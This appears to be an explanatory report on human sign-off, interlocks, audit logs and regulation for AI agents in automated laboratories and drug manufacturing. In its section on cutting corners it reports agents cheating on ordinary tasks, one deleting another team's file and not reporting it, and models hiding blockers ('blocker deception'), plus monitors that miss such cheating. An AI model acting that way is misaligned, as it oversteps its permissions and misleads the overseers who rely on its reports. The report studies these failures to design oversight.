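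Under the proposed framework, the software handles each whole operation in a fixed sequence. It records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the predicted path against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the result. In an example from chemical synthesis, an agent issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulator predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

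The mathematics is sound, but any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reaction model and the sensors that supply *x*. The model is weakest for unfamiliar reactions, which are the kind research laboratories exist to study. *Safe-SDL* also takes its examples from other groups' systems and leaves results from its own deployments to later versions.

Other designers have borrowed from it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulator that tests each run against limits on container volume, robot clearance and stirring speed, and against a table of chemicals that must not come into contact. Such a table could catch some chemical hazards that the Toronto checks could not detect, but only those from combinations that somebody has entered.

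### A simulator and a human reader

At the University of Cambridge, AI models wrote the control software for a microscope that forms images with helium atoms, but they did not operate the microscope. In *AI-designed and AI-implemented control systems for bespoke scientific instrumentation*, Wang, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe how one model wrote each part of the software and a second reviewed it. The researchers ran the code on a simulated microscope, and a person inspected all of it before it controlled the real one.

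The simulator exposed a mistake that is easy to miss when reading the code. The code made the microscope wait until the sample reached its exact target position. Real position readings always fluctuate a little, so the scan would have waited forever. The simulated scan stalled when noise was added to its position readings. A person spotted the problem, and the model changed the code to accept any position within five nanometres of the target.

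The simulator left out slow thermal drift, communication delays and the way motors stop in slightly different places depending on their direction of travel. Wang, Ward and colleagues also warn that a second model cannot reliably detect silent errors, such as two devices with unsynchronized clocks. They consider human inspection of every script essential.

That standard was practical because the software only had to be written once. It took about three weeks, compared with many months for the earlier hand-written version, and the microscope ran the new code without faults. An agent that writes a new script after each result would need a reviewer on call day and night. A reasonable compromise for such agents is that people inspect the routines that move the equipment, and the agent chooses among those routines and fills in values within set limits. Du and colleagues recommend this arrangement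 for procedures that a laboratory repeats.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a device or program, independent of the agent, that blocks an unsafe equipment state. For example, an interlock can keep a shutter closed while someone is in the room. Du and colleagues advise laboratories to treat an agent as a fallible operator and to build limits into the equipment's own control system wherever possible. Instructions in the agent's prompt do not count as a safety limit, because the model may misinterpret them.

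The best interlocks need no software. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure before a vessel can explode. The disk works even if every computer has failed.

Software interlocks protect only against what they can detect. At the Advanced Photon Source, a program called BAIT MCP passes agents' commands to a queue that runs only one operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the queue rejects the command. But the queue cannot detect an operator moving the same motor by hand. BAIT MCP also does not require a person's approval, because its designers left that to the software that runs the agent. A laboratory that connected BAIT MCP to an agent without adding an approval step would have no human check, even though each program was working as designed.

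### Emergency stops and safe end states

An interlock acts automatically, but someone usually has to press an emergency stop, so safety engineers treat the stop as a backup. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the main protection is a light curtain, a row of beams that halts the robot when anything crosses them. After any stop, the robot stays still until an operator resets it. An agent should not be able to perform that reset, because it could then clear a stop and carry on.

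Some equipment needs to stay powered when it stops. A humanoid robot falls over if it loses power, so its safe state is to stand still and keep its balance. If the ion trap at Duke loses its radio-frequency field, every ion escapes and staff have to reload the trap, so the agent needs an operator's approval to turn the field off.

An emergency stop can make a chemical reaction more dangerous. A reaction that gives off heat continues after the pump stops, because the ingredients are already in the vessel. If the stop also cuts the cooling and the stirrer, the temperature may climb faster than before. This is another reason to prefer the drop-by-drop plan in the *Safe-SDL* example, which keeps so little unreacted material in the vessel that closing the valve soon ends most of the heating. If the catalyst is added in a single large dose, an emergency stop can't remove it.

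A halt can also make a batch of medicine unsafe, even when it leaves the equipment safe. A half-mixed powder may contain too much of the drug in one place and too little in another, and microbes may grow in a solution that waits too long in a tank.

The people who approve a process should define a safe end state for each stage before that stage starts, including which devices stay on, which valves close, how long the material can wait and who decides what happens next. Commands that bring the equipment to this state should not have to wait for approval. Otherwise an agent could turn a heater on and then be unable to turn it off while the command is being checked.

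Someone also has to confirm that a stop has worked. Du and colleagues point out that a request to cancel does not prove that the equipment has stopped, and that an operation involving several systems may finish in some but not others. A missing reply also doesn't show whether a command was carried out, so if an agent resends an unanswered command to add a reagent, the vessel may receive two doses. The software should find out what the equipment did before it allows another attempt. Laboratories should rehearse these procedures. The Toronto team has not yet rehearsed its own emergency stop during a campaign.

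### What an audit log must record

An audit log lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and who allowed it. Taken together, the designs at Duke and the two accelerators suggest that each entry should contain:

- the time, and the person or agent that made the request
- the exact command, with all its values
- the limits that applied, including their version
- the decision, and which check or person made it
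- what the equipment did, according to its own sensors
- any lock, stop or manual override in force.

At Duke, the filter writes every decision to a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Such a log must include refusals, because a run of blocked requests may be the first sign that an agent has misunderstood its task. *Safe-SDL* proposes adding a digital signature to each entry, so that tampering would show, and keeping the agent's reasoning with its request.

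An agent's reasoning may help explain a mistake, but it is weak evidence of what happened. Du and colleagues do not accept an agent's statement that it has finished a job as proof. The software that runs the checks should write the log, and the result should come from the equipment.

Few of the designs explicitly record which version of the limits was in force, though this may be the most useful thing to record when a limit has changed. In Toronto, an entry with both the approved and the applied limit would have shown the mid-campaign increase at the next injection.

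## How well do agents and human reviewers catch dangerous or mistaken steps?

Sign-off protects a laboratory only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Without sign-off, the agent or the software has to detect the problem. In tests, agents and people both miss enough problems that neither should be the only check. They tend to miss different things, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

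### Recognising a hazard

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models with 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o answered nearly 87 per cent of the text-only questions correctly. But when models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored 70 per cent. The models averaged 70 per cent on the most common hazards and only 53 per cent on improper operation, the category closest to an agent's own commands.

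In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Fire is the worst of these outcomes, but someone relying on that answer might not think to wear heat-resistant gloves.

Long answers also had an advantage. The small model GPT-4o-mini came first in hazard identification, partly because it listed more hazards, but it fell behind GPT-4o when every model had to list the same number. A reviewer should therefore not take a long list of hazards as a sign of a careful assessment. Giving the models reference documents often made their answers worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that general safety material distracted the models from the details of the case.

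Those models are now old, but two tests from 2026 used newer ones and compared them with people. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 164 tasks based on pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. A model had to spot what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan a response. It could go ahead if the task was harmless, but had to stop and alert someone if the hazard was moderate, and refuse the task if the hazard was severe.

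*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real laboratory records, including photographs, spectra and instrument screens. Experienced researchers wrote 756 questions about what was happening in an experiment and what to do next.

| Test | What it measured | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABSHIELD | Multiple-choice answers | 78.5% (o3) | 92.0% |
| LABSHIELD | Overall safety score on open questions | 53.7% (GPT-5.2) | 87.3% |
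| LABSHIELD | Risk rating of moderate and severe hazards | 77.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 94.5% |
| LabOPBench | Judgements in organic synthesis (100 questions) | 43.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 45.9% (PhD participants), 31.0% (undergraduates) |

In LABSHIELD, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in about one in three moderate and severe cases, compared with about one in 18 for trained people. A good multiple-choice score did not predict safe behaviour. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory.

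Sun and colleagues also found that an AI model judged plans leniently. It gave GPT-4o's plans an average score of 78.4 out of 100, yet only 32.9 per cent of them matched what experts would have done. People's plans averaged 88.4, and 85.4 per cent of them matched. A laboratory that uses one model to approve another's plans may be falsely reassured in the same way.

People did much worse in LabOPBench, where five PhD participants averaged 45.9 per cent, barely ahead of the best model. The questions were open-ended and answers could earn partial marks, so this score does not mean that they were wrong more than half the time. Five people are also too few for a precise comparison. Still, a doctorate evidently does not ensure that a reviewer can understand an unfamiliar experiment from a photograph and a few lines of context, so the person who signs off should know the particular process.

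The models were weakest on the work that follows a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where the right action depends on what has already happened. When Li and colleagues swapped the pictures for ones from other experiments, the models' average score fell from 37.5 to 19.3 per cent. This shows that the models were using the pictures, but they still earned about half of their original score without the right ones.

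None of these tests included the models released in November 2026, which would probably score higher. *Safe-SDL*, the framework with the formula for a safe region, argues that benchmark failures justify safety checks outside the model. Better scores would weaken that argument but not defeat it, because even the trained people in LABSHIELD misjudged some serious hazards.

### Writing a correct protocol

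An agent can recognise every hazard and still write the wrong volume. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in detail, using a system of the same name that turns a chemist's written request into steps for the robot Big Kahuna. They tested it on five experiments. The easiest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest was a synthesis that stopped reactions at six different times. They wrote the correct procedure for each experiment by hand, ran 20 versions of the system ten times each and compared the results.

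For the steps, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's steps that were correct with the share of the required steps that it included. A perfect score is 1. For the amounts of chemicals, they calculated:

error = √(average squared difference from the correct amount) ÷ (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

The best version for amounts had an error of about 0.03, and the best version for steps had an F1 score of about 0.87. The choice of model made the largest difference. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems, cut the error in amounts by 83 per cent when several agents shared the work. Both models are now old, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of mistake to expect than to how often mistakes happen now.

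A low average error can hide one bad vial. If 99 of a plan's 100 amounts are exactly right and one is wrong by 30 per cent of the range, the formula gives an error of only 0.03. A laboratory that tests an agent this way should also look at the largest single error.

The mistakes were often simple misreadings. GPT-4o treated a 1 per cent solution of one ingredient as the pure chemical, which would have left the vials with about a hundredth of the intended amount. In another experiment, an agent used a calculation tool with fixed rules to work out concentrations, but got a wrong result because it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia".

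Panapitiya and colleagues then had three data scientists and software engineers, who knew little chemistry, answer the system's questions. They did not look for mistakes. On the easy and moderately difficult experiments, the results were worse than when an automatic reply told the system to use its best judgement, so people who do not understand the questions can make the plan worse.

An engineer with long experience of the robot did much better, and their corrections improved the steps and amounts in most of the experiments. But the engineer missed that one plan lacked important stirring commands, another had caps and stirring rates on the wrong plates, and a third set a stirring rate of zero and added a needless delay. Panapitiya and colleagues say such details are easy to overlook when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals.

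One reviewer and five experiments are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the case is still informative because it resembles a real sign-off. A competent person, told to make the plan as accurate as possible, missed things that a simple program could catch. For example, software could reject any plan that lists a heated plate without a stirring rate, and it would remain just as reliable after a hundred plans.

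### When safe settings are dangerous together

Stirring often helps to cool a reaction, so a missing stirring command can matter even though it may look trivial in a long list of steps. In an invented example, a reactor receives an ingredient that gives off heat as it reacts. A slow feed releases 40 watts and a fast feed releases 80. The cooling system can remove up to 100 watts with fast stirring, but only 50 with slow stirring.

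| | Fast stirring (removes 100 W) | Slow stirring (removes 50 W) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feed (releases 40 W) | Safe | Safe |
| Fast feed (releases 80 W) | Safe | Overheats |

Each feed rate and each stirring speed is safe in at least one combination, so a check that looks at one setting at a time would allow all four combinations. A human reviewer could make the same mistake by approving the faster feed on Monday and the slower stirring on Tuesday. Once overheating starts, the danger grows, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter and so release heat faster.

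A limit on the combination of settings would fix this. In this example, the software would subtract the heat released from the heat removed and block any plan with a negative result. The fast feed with slow stirring gives 50 − 80 = −30, so the software would block it. But people can write such a limit only if they know that the two settings affect each other, and they may not know this for a new reaction.

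In one question, Zhou and colleagues asked which pair of substances is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents, but GPT-4o chose two substances that both damage the liver and whose effects only add up. It treated similar poisons as if they must strengthen each other.

A table of forbidden pairs helps, but it becomes hard to complete as the number of chemicals grows. Thirty chemicals make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Standard laboratory advice, which does not require a complete table, is to assume that any mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient and to treat substances of unknown toxicity as toxic. An agent can follow this advice too, but it will then send more harmless plans to a person.

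Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to the Toronto system. Kang, Leong and colleagues released the agent in June 2026. The Toronto campaign did not include it, so the campaign's results don't show how well such an agent works.

Before relying on El Agente Seguro or a similar agent, a laboratory should test it on plans whose hazards are already known, including dangerous plans in which each ingredient looks harmless alone. The laboratory should count the dangerous plans that the agent passes and the safe ones that it flags. Missing a dangerous plan matters more, but chemists would learn to ignore an agent that raised too many false alarms.

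### Cutting corners and leaving out problems

An agent may also understand a task but cheat on it, or do it badly and not mention the problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The worst of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent.

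Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent clearing an instrument's queue could do something similar to another group's samples.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous version. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception." Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

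Gray Swan and OpenAI did not run these tests in laboratories, where the rates may be higher or lower. Even if an agent cheated in only 0.8 per cent of laboratory runs, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 55 per cent, assuming the runs were independent.

Omissions are a particular problem for sign-off because reviewers cannot object to what the agent leaves out. A second AI model that monitors the first may help, but it can miss things too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used such a monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates it found as minimum estimates. Laboratory reviewers should therefore see the instrument's records as well as the agent's summary.

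### A safe run with a wrong conclusion

Approving steps in advance also doesn't check how results are interpreted, as the correction to the A-Lab's best-known paper shows. Software identified the robots' products from X-ray measurements, and outside researchers questioned the laboratory's claims about what it had made. The dispute did not concern the robots' safety.

Every step of such a run could have passed the checks in Toronto and at Duke University, because a wrong interpretation does not break any limit. A person approving the experiment in advance could not have caught the error either, because the measurements did not yet exist.

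A conclusion needs its own review after the run, by someone who can examine the raw measurements and did not help interpret them the first time. The chemists who checked the Toronto agent's identification of the dye did something close to this. This review takes time, but a laboratory can reserve it for the few results it intends to publish or build on.

### What happens to a reviewer's attention

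Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured it in a process-control simulation. The 24 participants managed faults with a program that suggested a diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how much information each participant looked up before accepting the suggestion.

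Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. People who had seen the program fail during training checked more, though still not always enough. This suggests that laboratory reviewers learn caution more from seeing a program make mistakes than from being warned that it can.

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing systems in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of those decisions may have been right, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient. But when alerts are constant, a clinician who rightly dismisses most of them can easily dismiss an important one out of habit.

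An AI agent's requests may be even harder to judge, because a language model's explanations are fluent whether or not they are correct. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 30 per cent of graduate researchers surveyed at the University of Notre Dame expressed moderate to high trust in AI models' suggestions. The survey did not measure how often these researchers approved something wrong.

### An error that no single review could reveal

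In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure that even an attentive reviewer would probably have missed. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or an expected result. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team had to approve every classification.

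Bhandari and the company compared several months of the tool's classifications by site and found that it had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. Each classification had looked reasonable on its own. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing, but this site did packaging.

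The comparison worked because many ratings together can reveal a problem that a single rating cannot. Suppose that a tenth of deviations at similar sites are high risk (an invented figure). A single medium rating is then unremarkable, but if the packaging site reports 60 deviations and the tool rates none of them high risk, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. That pattern is a strong reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the tool is wrong, because packaging may really be less risky.

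After the review, the company required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. The same control would suit a laboratory agent that moves to a new instrument or a new kind of chemistry.

Trend review revealed the pattern only after staff had handled the misclassified deviations as minor ones. It can find a persistent error across many small decisions, but this delay makes it a poor way to prevent a single accident such as an explosion.

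### Should a person check every step?

Despite the many examples of human error, there is still a good case for having people check every step. Trained people in LABSHIELD were far better than the models at judging serious hazards. A person can also see that an experiment is pointless or that a summary does not fit the data. And if people check only some of the steps, they may skip the one that causes an accident.

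But LABSHIELD tested people who knew they were looking for hazards. A reviewer in a working laboratory sees mostly harmless requests. In Toronto, the software rejected only a few of the agent's tool calls. Someone reviewing those hundreds of calls by hand would have had very little practice at rejecting them and could have started approving them out of habit.

The disagreement depends on how much reviewers' attention falls as the number of requests rises, and on how well the laboratory can sort risky requests from routine ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. If a tired reviewer looks at all of them and catches half of the dangerous ones, one gets through on average.

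Now suppose that software handles the routine requests and sends 50 to a reviewer who has time to catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If both dangerous requests are among the 50, an average of 0.2 gets through. If the software wrongly treats one of them as routine, the average rises to 1.1, slightly worse than reviewing everything, so selective review is better only when the software sorts requests well.

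The sorting should therefore depend on features that software can determine without the agent's opinion, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a chemical, device or combination of settings for the first time. The engineer's experience with AutoLabs suggests that software should also check every plan for the small details that experts overlook.

Human reviewers' time is also best spent on rare, irreversible steps, which give them something to decide and are few enough that they can look at the original data. These reviewers should also have the authority to delay the work, because even a careful person will learn to approve if only refusals cause trouble.

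Random sampling of the routine steps can then show whether the sorting works. If 5 per cent of them contain an error, a reviewer has to check 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent do, the reviewer has to check 299. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error, and if they recognise only half, the second rises to about 600. Sampling can therefore help estimate how often common errors occur, but it cannot protect against a rare disaster.

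A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers look at the same summary. Two people who each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but both will miss a problem that the summary leaves out. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a sensor reading, the balance's record of how much powder it dispensed, or a repeat measurement on another instrument.

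Laboratories could also test their reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless plan with a known mistake to the queue, blocking it from reaching the equipment and recording whether the reviewer notices. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that such exercises would also make people check more carefully. Under the draft EU rules for drug manufacturing, a company that has tested a model less because a person reviews its output would have to monitor that person's performance like any other manual process.

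## What does drug manufacturing regulation leave to people?

A research laboratory can mostly decide for itself which of an agent's actions need sign-off, but a drug manufacturer has less choice because the law already reserves certain decisions for people. Most of these rules are older than AI agents. The US rules for finished medicines date from 1978 and do not mention AI, but they cover every procedure, record and batch, whoever or whatever prepared it.

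### Decisions reserved for people

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces good manufacturing practice (GMP). Its rules for finished medicines, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, give the quality unit a role in decisions at every stage from the arrival of ingredients to the release of the product.

| Decision | What the quality unit must do | Section |
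|---|---|---|
| Using a delivery of an ingredient | Release it after sampling and testing | 211.84 |
| Setting a specification | Approve or reject it | 211.22 |
| Adopting or changing a production procedure | Review and approve it, as the departments concerned must also do | 211.100 |
| Continuing with part-made material | Approve or reject it | 211.110 |
| Reprocessing a batch that failed | Review and approve the reprocessing first | 211.115 |
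| Releasing a batch | Review and approve its production records | 211.192 |

Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the firm must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield above the permitted maximum.

Staff must follow the approved procedures, and must record and justify any departure from them. An agent that finds a better mixing speed halfway through a batch therefore can't simply use it, unless the procedure already allows that speed.

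These sections do not explicitly require the quality unit to be made up of humans. The federal definition refers to "any person or organizational element" that the firm designates, and its drafters had no reason to think about software. FDA has since made its view clear in a warning letter to the company Purolea, described below.

In the EU, the Qualified Person makes the equivalent decision. Under Annex 16 of the EU GMP guidelines, certifying a batch means confirming that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with GMP and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person may rely on other people's checks but needs good grounds to do so. An agent could collect the test results and list the deviations for the Qualified Person, but it could not certify the batch.

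### What software may do inside an approved process

US rules let drug manufacturers use computers and other automatic equipment for any function it performs satisfactorily, as long as staff check the equipment under a written programme. Staff must also verify a computer system's inputs and outputs, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. Only authorised staff may change a master record, the template for every batch of a product.

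Automation can reduce the number of people a step requires. When one worker weighs out an ingredient, a second has to confirm that the weight is correct, the container is properly labeled and the quality unit has released the ingredient. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough to make these checks. The same reduction from two people to one applies to adding the ingredients and calculating the yield, so the law still requires one human check at each of the three steps.

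Software can also adjust a running process. In FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance document, the agency explains that minor adjustments do not typically need extra approval from the quality unit if they meet three conditions:

- The adjustment stays within limits that the firm has set in advance and can justify scientifically.
- The quality unit has approved those limits in the master record and the control strategy.
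- The quality unit reviews the production data before it approves or rejects the batch.

Suppose the approved force for a tablet press is 10 to 14 kilonewtons (invented figures). To keep the tablets equally hard, the control software may raise the force from 11.8 to 12.3 without anyone approving the change, but it may not raise it to 14.5.

This closely resembles the campaign approval in Toronto, but the factory version adds a required final review before the product can reach anyone. The quality unit would also have to approve any change to the limits.

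In real-time release testing, the manufacturer judges a batch from measurements made during production, which replace some or all of the laboratory tests on the finished product. Regulators must first accept this approach for the product. It can save days of waiting, but the quality unit or the Qualified Person still decides whether to release the batch.

The approach suits continuous manufacturing, in which material flows through linked machines without stopping and staff cannot easily set some aside for testing. The FDA draft lets the quality unit treat several linked steps as one phase, if it decides to do so before production starts. An instrument on the line can then take the measurements.

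Some companies want to replace the measurement with a process model, a mathematical description that predicts the quality of the material. FDA considers current models insufficient for this. For example, a model of a mixer may assume that the powder mixes evenly. If powder clumps on the mixer's walls, the model still predicts an even mixture.

US industry groups disagreed with FDA, as Eglovitch reported in *Advanced manufacturing* (2025). They argued that models alone can show that a batch is uniform, and that excluding this option could hold back new production methods. FDA's position is safer, because a model's predictions cannot reveal a fault that the model leaves out.

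### The Purolea warning letter

FDA has already acted against one drug manufacturer over its use of AI agents. Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including some it sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the site in October 2025 and sent the company a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

Purolea's owner told the inspectors that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA does not describe the agents as controlling equipment, but such documents determine what goes into a medicine and how staff make it.

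The company had not reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules. FDA cited this as a violation of section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

Purolea had also distributed its products without process validation, the work of showing that a process reliably gives a product of the right quality. When the inspectors raised this, the owner replied that the AI agent had never said it was required.

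A proofreader could have corrected every error in the agents' documents without noticing that a whole study was missing. To catch an omission like this, a reviewer needs a list of legal requirements taken from the regulations rather than from the agent.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, FDA requires any output or recommendation from an agent to be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. An agent therefore cannot act as the quality unit, even if the 1978 definition might seem to allow it.

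FDA's letter is weak evidence of how the agency would treat an agent that controls equipment within approved limits, because FDA was writing to one company and its examples were procedures and specifications. Taken literally, the demand in the letter would also cover every small change an agent made to a machine setting, which would be stricter than the agency's own draft on minor adjustments.

Purolea would have been in serious trouble even if it had not used AI. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It also failed to test ingredients properly, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. The case is therefore weak evidence about well-run plants, where experienced staff would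 know that a process needs validation.

The lawyer Kalie Richardson read the letter as an objection to the missing review, not to the use of AI for drafting (Eglovitch, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026). Richardson also suspected that nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to recognise the AI's mistakes. If so, a signature from one of its staff would have done little to protect patients.

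### FDA guidance on AI in production

FDA has no separate regulation for AI in drug production and applies its existing rules. Tina Kiang, who directs the regulations and guidance division in the agency's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, describes AI as "very intelligent software" whose output people use to make decisions. *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports her advice that manufacturers should validate a model for its particular use and keep the records for inspectors. The quality unit controls how the company uses the model's output.

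In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a given purpose. A company states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role and assesses the risk. It then plans tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

Tian (2026), in *AI/ML*, applied these steps to a published case study of a continuous tablet line. Tian works at FDA but was not presenting agency policy. In the case study, a small neural network predicts the concentration of the drug in the final powder blend, and a controller uses the predictions to adjust the mix of ingredients entering the line. The controller looks for the adjustments that give the lowest value of *J*:

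*J* = Σ (target − predicted concentration)² + *ρ* × Σ (change in the control signal)²

The first sum grows as the predicted concentration moves away from the target, and the second grows when the controller makes abrupt changes. A higher *ρ* therefore produces more gradual adjustments. Engineers choose *ρ*, the target and how far ahead the controller predicts, so the controller has far less freedom than an agent that writes its own plan.

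The case study compared this system with two conventional controllers on a simulated line.

| Controller | Overshoot after a new target | Time to settle | Largest error after a disturbance | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional 1 | 0% | 183 s | 37.1% | 486 s |
| Conventional 2 | 46.9% | 288 s | 4.4% | 190 s |
| Neural network | 0% | 85 s | 1.56% | 0 s |

The neural network's recovery time is zero because the concentration never left the permitted band of 2 per cent around the target. The results are impressive, but a real line has faults that a simulation may leave out.

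Tian rates the consequences of a wrong decision as high, because an uneven blend could put too much or too little of the drug in a tablet. But the overall risk is only medium, because a separate near-infrared sensor also monitors the blend, and the line diverts any material that fails. If a manufacturer removed the sensor, the neural network's risk rating should be higher.

More guidance should follow. The 2026 agenda of FDA's drug centre includes guidance on AI and machine learning in pharmaceutical manufacturing (Eglovitch, *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies and AI*, 2026). In July, the centre added a supplement on checking the software of AI-based systems in drug manufacturing (Eglovitch, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, 2026). The agenda does not commit FDA to publishing either document.

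### Draft Annex 22 in the European Union

The EU is writing rules specifically for AI. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, was open for consultation from July to October 2025. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it in cooperation with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The final version will also affect manufacturers outside Europe, because those that export to the EU have to meet EU GMP.

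The draft applies to critical applications, meaning uses of AI that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, manufacturers should use only models that do not keep learning while in use (static) and that always give the same output for the same input (deterministic).

The draft rules out language models and other generative AI for critical applications. Making a language model more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next word would not exempt it, because the draft excludes language models by name. In non-critical work, a manufacturer may use them if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable, which the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

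*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) notes that the draft does not use the word "agent". The exclusion still covers an agent built on a language model, because such an agent counts as generative AI.

The models that remain have to meet several requirements:

- An expert in the process describes the model's intended use, including rare kinds of input, before acceptance testing starts.
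- The manufacturer tests the model on data that played no part in its development.
- The model performs at least as well as the process it replaces.
- The model has a confidence threshold, and the manufacturer considers having it answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low.
- The model, its software and the surrounding process are under change control, so any change to them prompts a decision about whether to test again.

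The third requirement is hard to meet. Drapeau, a consultant to drug manufacturers, says that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. They would have to measure that rate before they could set a pass mark for the model.

Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs a decision that a person makes. The manufacturer must then include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's use, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records. If the process is critical and the model was lightly tested, someone may have to review every output.

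The monitoring matters because a reviewer's performance can decline without changing the model's test results. Suppose a lightly tested model misses ten of every 100 serious faults and its reviewer catches eight of those ten, so two get through. If the reviewer grows tired and catches only three, seven get through.

Sachin Bhandari, the consultant whose client's tool underrated deviations at a packaging site, writes in Pharmaceutical Online that monitoring a human reviewer is harder than testing software, because most teams have much less practice at showing that a person reviews consistently. A company that chose human review to save effort might therefore end up with more work.

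### A vial inspector and a process-adjusting agent

Two examples show where the draft sets its limit. In the first, a classifier checks photographs of filled vials and rejects vials that are cracked or contain particles. According to IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the trade body for research-based drug companies, some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled injectable product. Manual inspection is slow, and older software rejects many good vials.

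The classifier is critical because a missed glass fragment could end up in a patient. It is still acceptable in principle because the manufacturer has frozen it and it always produces the same result for the same photograph.

The manufacturer would first measure how well its human inspectors detect defects. Suppose it gives them 200 defective vials, 150 with fibres and 50 with glass (all invented figures).

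| | Fibres caught | Glass caught | All defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | 136 of 150 (91%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Classifier | 147 of 150 (98%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |

The classifier performs better overall but is much worse at finding glass, which is probably the more dangerous defect. The draft allows a separate pass mark for each subgroup, and a sensible manufacturer would set one for glass. The manufacturer would also need a pass mark for good vials, because a classifier could catch every defect by rejecting every vial.

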